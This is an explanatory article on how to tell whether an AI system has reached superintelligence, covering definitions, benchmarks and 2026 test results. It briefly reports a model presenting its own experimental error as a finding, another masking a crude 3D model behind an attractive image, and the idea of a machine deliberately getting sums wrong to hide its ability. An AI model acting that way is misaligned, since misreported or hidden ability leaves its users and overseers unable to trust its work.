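# Signs that an AI system has reached superintelligence

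## What superintelligence means and what a sign of it must show

Superintelligence is intelligence far above that of humans in virtually all domains. The word nearly always refers to AI, as in artificial superintelligence (ASI). One step below it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Neither definition includes a test for whether a system meets it, so a company could in principle build a superintelligence and people could still disagree about whether it had. To settle such disagreements, people look for signs, which are observable facts about a system, such as the work it can do or the problems it has solved, that are evidence of superintelligence.

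### Bostrom's definition

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the word to any intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". His 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* had already set a similar standard, under which a superintelligence must far outdo even the most capable people in nearly every field. He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields.

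A superintelligence must be far better than humans across a wide range of domains. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an example of a machine with neither the margin nor the range. It could only play chess, and it was not vastly better at it than the best humans. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is a harder case because it outperforms the world's top scientists at that task. But it still lacks the range, because it has no ability comparable to a person's outside protein structure.

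Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do intellectual work that no individual could, but he did not think they were integrated enough to count as a single intellect. They also do worse than one person at many things. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

In the 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms a superintelligence might take. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, describes them as follows. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves with more of them or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however long they take, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

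The forms suit different tasks. In the summary's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others, and so do whatever they can do. In the short run, though, they would look different from outside. Timing how quickly a system finishes ordinary work would reveal a speed superintelligence but might not reveal a quality superintelligence that works at human pace.

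### Graded definitions

Under Bostrom's definition, a system either is superintelligent or is not. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a scale instead. It rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with humans, and on generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. The scale has five levels of performance above level 0, which is for things like calculators.

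| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems that Morris and colleagues placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
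| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish |

The same five levels apply to general systems. "Competent AGI" matches most older ideas of AGI, and a general system at level 5 is an ASI, which can do a wide range of tasks at a standard no human can match.

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. An examiner would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate, fluent English speakers. The overall rating depends on the minimum level a system reaches across most tasks, so a system can excel at some tasks and still get a low rating. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. Being far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them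 at others is called uneven ability, or jaggedness. It is a problem for almost every proposed sign, because an examiner who happens to test tasks the system is good at will overrate it.

The scale is less exact than its percentiles suggest. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count, or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, also concludes that the link between percentiles and levels must be specified further. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the scale for having five steps for performance but only two for generality, narrow and general. Google researchers have since begun to address which tasks to include,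 proposing in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match.

### Better than whom?

Any definition of this kind needs a human comparison group. It might be the median person, an expert, the best individual alive or a large organisation, and the choice matters a great deal.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with "Competent AGI", but the match is loose, because the median adult who can translate Spanish is a far better translator than the median adult. To count as ASI, a system must be superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, which rules out AlphaFold and AlphaGo. It must also outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human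 experts, whose size the report specifies in some detail.

This last condition puts their ASI well above level 5 of the earlier scale, even though Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers. Suppose a system is slightly better than the best living specialist in every field, but loses to a thousand specialists who spend a few years on one problem. It is an ASI on the 2023 scale, because it outperforms 100% of humans, but not yet under the 2026 definition. The gap may be smaller in practice, because Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of copies as a single ASI. Software is easy to copy, and if the copies cooperated well, a system that beat every individual might soon beat the groups too.

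Genewein and colleagues concede that a lower bar is possible. A system that only reaches expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, since it would fall between their AGI and their ASI. This view is plausible because no human is an expert in everything. They don't set exact thresholds because they treat intelligence as a continuum, a view they base on a formal measure of average performance over all computable tasks. Leaving the thresholds open is reasonable in a report about how AI might develop, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular system qualifies. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because one compares it with individuals and the other with institutions.

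The US government now uses the word differently. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, made "Super Intelligence" the administration's name for all AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order gives the new term the same scope as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. The term's appearance in an official US text therefore does not mean that any system has reached the threshold Bostrom or DeepMind had in mind.

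### From a definition to a sign

A sign of something is different from its definition, as fever and infection show. An infection is the invasion of the body by a microbe that multiplies there. A doctor usually cannot see this happening, but can take the patient's temperature. Fever is not part of the definition of infection. Heatstroke causes a high temperature without any microbe, and some infected people never have a fever. Fever is still a useful sign because it is easy to observe and more common among infected people than among others.

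A sufficient sign of superintelligence occurs only in superintelligent systems, so seeing it once proves that a system is superintelligent. A necessary sign occurs in all superintelligent systems, so any system that lacks it is not superintelligent. A necessary sign can still be almost useless as positive evidence. For example, any superintelligence could multiply two ten-digit numbers, but pocket calculators can do this too.

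Ruling a system out is generally easier than ruling it in. Morris and colleagues point out that an examiner can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. They discuss five tests that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed for AGI, including understanding a film, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They write that failing some of these may indicate that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing all five would be enough to show that it is one. Failing the cooking test may not rule a system out, because cooking requires a body and most definitions of AGI cover only non-physical tasks.

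Superintelligence leaves more room for argument because its definitions say "virtually all" domains, so someone defending the claim can always attribute a failure to the few exceptions. A system may also have an ability that nobody sees in use. Morris and colleagues argue for judging what a system could do rather than what people have deployed it to do, since legal and social obstacles can prevent people from deploying a capable system. For example, they rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best images.

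Most real signs of superintelligence are neither necessary nor sufficient. The useful measure of such a sign is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the system is superintelligent than if it is not.

likelihood ratio = P(sign, if superintelligent) ÷ P(sign, if not superintelligent)

Here P stands for probability. A ratio of 1 means that the sign is no evidence at all, and the further the ratio rises above 1, the stronger the evidence. To apply it, one starts with the odds before seeing the sign and multiplies:

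odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

An example with invented numbers shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose that 1,000 people visit a clinic and 100 of them have an infection, so the odds that a given visitor is infected are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Fever occurs in 80 of the 100 infected visitors (80%) and 90 of the 900 others (10%), so the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 8 gives 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. Counting the visitors directly gives the same answer, since 80 of the 170 with a fever are infected. Fever is a fairly strong sign here, raising the probability of infection from 10% to 47%, but a doctor who diagnosed an infection from fever alone would still be wrong about 53% of the time.

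Now suppose it is a very hot day and 450 of the 900 uninfected visitors have a raised temperature. The number of infected visitors with a fever is the same as before, but the likelihood ratio falls to 1.6 and the probability that a visitor with a fever is infected is only about 15%. The strength of a sign as evidence depends as much on how often it appears without the condition as on how often it appears with it.

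Applying this to AI is harder for two reasons. First, a hospital can count fevers among patients with laboratory-confirmed infections, but there are no confirmed superintelligences to count, so the upper figure in the ratio has to come from an argument about what such a system would do. Second, the lower figure changes as ordinary AI improves. Beating every human at chess may once have looked like a strong sign of general intelligence, but it is now very weak evidence because Stockfish can do it and can do nothing else. Any likelihood ratio for a sign of superintelligence is thus a judgement that will soon be out of date.

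### The candidate signs

Five signs come up most often, each with its own reasoning behind it.

- A system might do work once reserved for humans, which is how OpenAI's charter defines AGI: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work".
- It might learn new skills faster than people do, and Morris and colleagues consider learning essential to generality because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use in advance.
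- Acting for long periods without supervision is a sign that Bostrom anticipated when he wrote that a general superintelligence would be capable of independent initiative and of making its own plans.
- He also expected a superintelligence to improve itself and to lead to more advanced successors, through better hardware and through changes to its own source code.
- Finally, a system might solve open problems and produce new ideas, and Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, describes a proposal that a superintelligence would have to keep generating outputs that people find novel and can learn from.

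None of the five is a measure of consciousness. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition because it concerns how a system works rather than what it can do, and because scientists have not agreed on how to detect it in a machine. Bostrom's 1998 definition also left open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experiences.

Whether a superintelligence has good values is also a separate question. Bostrom thought its highest goal could be to serve humanity, but that it could just as well care only about making as many paperclips as possible. He allowed that it might surpass humans at moral reasoning, to the extent that ethical questions can be settled by reasoning. An examiner could try to test that ability, but whether the system would act on its conclusions depends on its motivations, which Bostrom thought its designers would have to specify.

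## Doing the work once reserved for humans

The most familiar of the five signs is a machine doing work that only people used to do. To measure this, an examiner has to decide which tasks to test, which people to compare the system with, how far ahead of them it must be (the margin), and on what share of the tasks it must be ahead (the breadth). Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory had an excellent comparison group, but the margin was only one point in a six-game match, and the breadth covered only chess.

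### Chess, Go and the Turing test

Chess became a marker because many people thought playing it well took general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue proved him wrong by examining about 200 million positions a second. The board game Go has far too many possible moves for that method, so it became the next marker. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one.

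In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a five-minute version in 2025. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

Sceptics who drop a marker once a machine reaches it are often accused of moving the goalposts, but they may drop it because it was never a good sign. Deep Blue could only play chess and AlphaGo could only play Go, which supports this explanation. Hofstadter's guess in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence was reasonable, and giving it up after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 was a response to evidence.

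The complaint is stronger for the Turing test. GPT-4.5 could also write code, translate and answer questions on most subjects, so anyone who had named the test as proof of general intelligence and then dismissed the result should explain why. But the test was never suitable for detecting superintelligence, because the machine only has to seem human, and a superintelligence would have to hide its superiority to do that. Turing noted that a machine might need to get sums wrong on purpose to avoid giving itself away.

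Stating the standard in advance prevents much of this argument. Bostrom's 1998 definition already required breadth, so asking what else a champion Go program can do is not a new demand. But Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence did rise between 2023 and 2026, from beating individuals to beating large groups. Genewein and colleagues set it that high to avoid having to define exactly where an individual AI ends and a collective of AIs begins.

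### DeepMind's expert-group bar

Their comparison group consists of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. This is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI must reliably outperform such a group and also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so it would finish in a year or less what took the group a decade, which for 20,000 people is 200,000 person-years of work.

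A bigger group does not always do better work. For example, 20,000 people would write a poor novel. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare the ASI with the best that people could achieve on each task, whether as one outstanding individual or as a group of the ideal size.

Genewein and colleagues fixed the human baseline at 2010 technology because people can do more with better tools and textbooks. Without a fixed date, a system that beat the experts of one decade might lose to those of the next without getting any worse. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judged that ten years' work starting from 2010 technology would not be enough to do that.

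They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They rejected it partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher. People might still add something to AI systems that already far surpass them. The definition also invites the mistaken idea that humans would have no role. Even if people could add no thinking of their own, someone would still have to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile.

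This is a clear bar for superintelligence, but nobody can run the test, which would require recruiting 20,000 experts, taking away everything invented since 2010 and waiting ten years. The nearest real comparison is a problem that a whole field has failed to solve for decades. AI has recently proved mathematical conjectures of this kind, but few other fields have problems with such clear answers. The 2010 cutoff can also make the bar too easy, because a current system can run AlphaFold, while the imaginary experts would have to invent it first.

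### A formula for superiority

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tried to make the comparison something an examiner could calculate. The top level of his scale, AAI-5, is superintelligence. An examiner sorts a large set of tasks into families, such as web research or software projects, and scores both the AI agent and a team of human experts from 0 to 1 on every task, under the same conditions and price limits. Each family then gets a margin:

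margin = (agent's average score − experts' average score) ÷ standard error

standard error = standard deviation of the task-by-task differences ÷ √(number of tasks)

The standard error estimates how much the average lead would vary by chance if the examiner drew a different sample of tasks. Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2, which corresponds roughly to the usual 95% standard for statistical significance. Coverage is the share of families that reach it:

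coverage = families with a margin of at least 2 ÷ all families

An agent has to meet six conditions on the same set of tasks.

| Condition | What the agent must show |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coverage | Coverage of at least 95%, and a margin of at least 2 in every family |
| Self-improvement | Returns on the resources it spends improving itself do not diminish in at least 80% of families, and diminish only slightly in the rest |
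| Coordination, embodiment and world model | At least 0.9 out of 1 for gains from agents working as a team, for controlling a robot (if it has one) and for giving accurate probabilities |
| Economic throughput | At least 0.9 for tasks completed to standard per dollar |
| Innovation | At least 0.8 for the rate at which it adds useful tools and improves itself, with logs and tests to prove that the changes caused the gains |
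| Overall score | Two fixed steps above the level for full AGI |

The first condition is odd, because a margin of 2 in every family already means 100% coverage. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the 95% as a reminder, but he treats 95% as enough in a later proof. For the last condition, one of his example steps divides the gap to a perfect score by about 2.7. An agent that counted as a full AGI with an overall score of 0.90 would then need about 0.986.

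Suppose the agent averages 0.90 in one family, the experts average 0.80, and the standard error is 0.04. The margin is 0.10 ÷ 0.04, or 2.5, so the family counts as superhuman. A test of 100 tasks would give that standard error if the differences had a standard deviation of 0.4. Now suppose the examiner uses 10,000 tasks and the agent leads by only 0.01.

| Tasks | Standard deviation | Standard error | Agent's lead | Margin |
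|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The second agent has the same margin as the first, although its lead is a tenth of the size. With enough tasks, any lead above zero will pass. The formula measures how sure an examiner can be that the agent is ahead at all, while superintelligence means being far ahead. Examiners could fix this by requiring a minimum lead or by dividing by the standard deviation instead, which would give 0.25 for the first agent and 0.025 for the second.

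The other conditions do not fill the gap. Chojecki lets examiners set the top of each scale in the overall score at an expert team's performance, and anything higher counts as 1. On such a scale, a system slightly better than the experts gets the same score as one vastly better. The self-improvement condition has the opposite problem, because a system could be far better than everyone at everything and still fail because it had stopped improving. Chojecki's paper is theoretical and he released no tasks, so no system has a real score.

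### Paid professional work

Most of the available evidence comes from a less demanding comparison, between AI systems and individual professionals doing paid work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations and compares AI output with that of professionals who average 14 years of experience. In the first results, from 2025, human raters preferred the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, in 47% of cases, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. That is close to parity with experienced people, but the tasks were self-contained and came with detailed instructions.

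Whole projects are much harder. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 of them, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. They include data analysis, architecture, 3D product design, animated video and audio. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and input files as the freelancer. Three human evaluators then compare the two results and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

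When Mazeika and colleagues published the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest success rate, at 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the current best may well be higher.

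Some of the gain probably came from a better harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and a way to act. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's leaderboard. Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out. These changes make the two scores harder to compare, but they make the later one a better estimate of what the model can do. Even $150 is well below the $633 an average project cost when a person did it.

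A perfect score would still not show superintelligence. It would mean that an agent had matched one competent freelancer on each project, which is a much lower bar than beating the best specialist, let alone a whole research field. The agent's breadth would be more impressive, since no freelancer can do professional work in all 23 of the test's categories. But the test leaves out physical work, work that involves talking to clients, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because an agent that fails five projects in six is not yet better than professionals at virtually everything.

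Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about both tests. They expect scores to rise as AI becomes more useful, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not mean AI could take over a whole profession.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore tried the models on its own staff's work. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how the results compared with the standards Epoch applies to employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.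 A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models and four others also fell short of the employee standard.

The test has a built-in bias against AI. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch has now partly automated that step. If examiners remove each task a model masters, models will always seem to fail at everything that remains. This is sensible for finding out what AI still cannot do, but measuring the share of all work it can do requires keeping the tasks it has mastered.

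The choice of tasks can also favour AI. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their 206 tasks come from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and law, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. That choice suits their purpose of comparing the latest models, but it is wrong for judging superintelligence, because "virtually all domains" includes the fields they left out.

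### Calculations in theoretical physics

AI does far better on research calculations in theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 of these from specialists across the field, asking for answers that were checkable, hard to guess and unpublished. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring speciality considerably longer.

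Many of the problems are variations on recent papers. One is to take a published calculation about a black hole in five-dimensional spacetime and find the equivalent result in four. An agent has to find the paper, adapt the equations, write a program to solve them numerically and take care at points where they break down. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to solve it. The agents worked with no hints, and the examiners marked only the final answers.

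GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average of about $2.30 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, got 27. Without internet access, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both got 46, although many of the problems depend on formulas from the research literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have effectively memorised much of that literature. Each agent took the test only once, so a difference of a few problems could be chance.

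At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and each corrected answer matched the model's. The one problem the model did miss, which no other model solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

This is much better evidence of superhuman ability than an exam score. The comparison group is world experts, and no physicist has the training to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. But apart from the occasional slip, the experts could also solve the problems, given a day each in their own speciality. The model's advantage is mostly in speed, cost and breadth, so it looks more like Bostrom's speed superintelligence, confined to calculation, than an intellect that can solve problems humans cannot.

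Calculation also comes late in physics research, after someone has a theory, asks a good question about it and turns the question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues write that current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. When asked for new problems, the agents tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues could not quantify these impressions from experience, but they are consistent with AI agents' lack of a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026, even though the agents had solved major problems in mathematics.

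### Uneven ability

GPT-6 Astra took both the physics test and Epoch's, with very different results. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. But when Hong and colleagues at Epoch asked it to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the length limit for their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, missing the error in its own set-up that a careful research assistant would probably have noticed.

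The agents' weaknesses do not match what people find difficult. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Some failures are also easy to miss. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, made with an image generator, of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block.

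Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the unevenness of AI abilities has changed in kind. He defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer, and judges Fable 5.2 to be almost there. In his view, the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. They are presumably also harder to test for, because an examiner can count wrong answers but must judge whether a chart is cluttered or a ring design is slightly unprofessional.

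The gap is largest in physical work, though it is shrinking quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) covers five robot-control tests that the company has followed since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best control program completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of every program designed specifically for robots. Playground still describes robots as slow and most tasks on real robots as unsolved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that robots struggle in unstructured surroundings such as ordinary homes, with self-driving vehicles as the main exception.

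Whether this counts against superintelligence depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, which includes nursing, plumbing and building. Definitions based on cognitive tasks leave out most of that work. Chojecki makes robot control optional for software-only agents if they meet stricter standards elsewhere. A paralysed physicist can still be brilliant, so it seems right not to require physical ability. But cognitive definitions make "doing the work once reserved for humans" a narrower sign than it sounds because, as Mollick points out, using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

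### When the missing tasks limit the whole job

A system might be better than every expert at most tasks and still be unable to do most jobs. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a system does 19 of them better than any human but does the last one acceptably only one time in ten. The system would be superhuman at 95% of the steps, but a client would get acceptable work at most one time in ten. Epoch's results look like this, since work that met 65% of the requirements was never good enough to use as it stood.

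When a system needs human help, the human's share of the work limits its speed. If experts need ten years for a project, and a system can do nine-tenths of it instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace, the project still takes a year. That only just reaches the tenfold speed-up that Genewein and colleagues had in mind. They expect any cognitive tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks. Companies would then have a strong reason to automate those tasks next, so the gap could close quickly.

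Counting tasks is a poor way to measure superiority unless the examiner also checks how the tasks fit together. DeepMind's bar includes this check because it requires a system to solve whole problems. A system that cannot do one essential step of a ten-year research project will not outperform the experts on the project, however good it is at the other steps. Chojecki multiplies his ten component scores instead of adding them, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

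Which tasks still need a human also matters. If a system only needs someone to carry out an experiment it has designed, it lacks a physical ability, which is little evidence about its intelligence. Needing a human to notice that its experiment is broken, or to choose which problem deserves a year's work, is a limit on its intelligence, because the rest of the work can be worthless if those judgements are wrong. A system that calculated better than any physicist but needed a physicist to choose its problems would lack the scientific creativity that Bostrom's definition requires.

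## Learning new skills faster than people

The AI models that did so well on theoretical physics had effectively memorised much of its literature. Their scores are good evidence of what they know, but weaker evidence of how they would cope with something new. That is why learning is a sign in its own right. "Learning faster than people" can mean three things:

- **Less clock time.** The system masters a skill in fewer hours.
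- **Fewer examples or actions.** It needs less practice at the skill itself.
- **Less total experience.** It needs less practice and earlier training combined.

A system can learn a skill in less time than a person but need far more practice. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone and overtook the chess engine Stockfish in about four hours. By then it had played roughly 20 million games against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 220,000.

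A system can also learn a skill in less time and from fewer examples than a person, yet draw on far more total experience. Suppose a language model and a student are both learning an invented code. The model masters it in a minute from five examples, while the student needs an hour and 20 examples. But the model has already been trained on trillions of words, and the student has heard perhaps a hundred million.

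### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills, and that skill alone is poor evidence of it. A developer can produce skill at a fixed task by building in the solution or by supplying unlimited practice. Deep Blue's designers gave it much of its chess knowledge, while AlphaZero learned from millions of games. Their great skill at chess didn't show how quickly either program could learn anything else. A test of intelligence therefore has to allow for what a system knew at the start and how much practice it has had.

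In simplified form, Chollet's measure for one task is:

efficiency = difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising measures how far a task differs from what the system has practised, and an overall rating averages the result over many tasks. Suppose a Spanish speaker and a Korean speaker take the same Italian lessons and reach the same standard in six months. The Korean speaker learned more efficiently because they started with less relevant knowledge.

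Nobody can calculate the full formula exactly, because it measures knowledge and experience by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce them, and no general method can find that length. Chollet therefore designed a practical test, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

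Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. But models may have been trained for both sets. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' number code for colours while solving a puzzle, although the prompt did not mention it. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles for training, which leaves a model with little to learn during the test.

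ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game allows some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to do it.

The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers checked that up to a million random moves would not complete any level after the first.

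For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and earned about $130 per session, plus $5 for every game they finished. A game stayed in the test only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level.

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person cannot solve them all. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

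The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each level that the AI completes:

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed it. If five people complete a level in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 actions, the baseline is 20. With an even number of players, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.

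| AI's actions | (20 ÷ AI's actions)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Squaring the ratio heavily penalises trial and error. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the surrounding text and the scoring page both give a maximum of 1.15.

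A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, scores 0.64 on the fifth and never completes the sixth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.64) ÷ 21, or about 63%. No game can score above 100%, and the final result is the average over all games.

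Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model could think for a day before every move without losing any points. The test therefore measures how many actions a model needs to learn, but not how much time. The score is also capped at 100%, so a system that needed a tenth of the baseline actions would get the same final score as one that exactly matched the baseline.

### The 2026 results

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

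In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, partly by writing the rules of each game as logical statements and inventing a shorthand to plan its moves.

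ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter, the first model to do so, and that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not stated |

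ARC Prize also lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness. This is probably its adapter score, because Gemini 4 Argon's score in the same list matches its own adapter score.

These results are far above an average person's. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimated in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on harder, private games, so it probably beat the average tester even with the standard harness.

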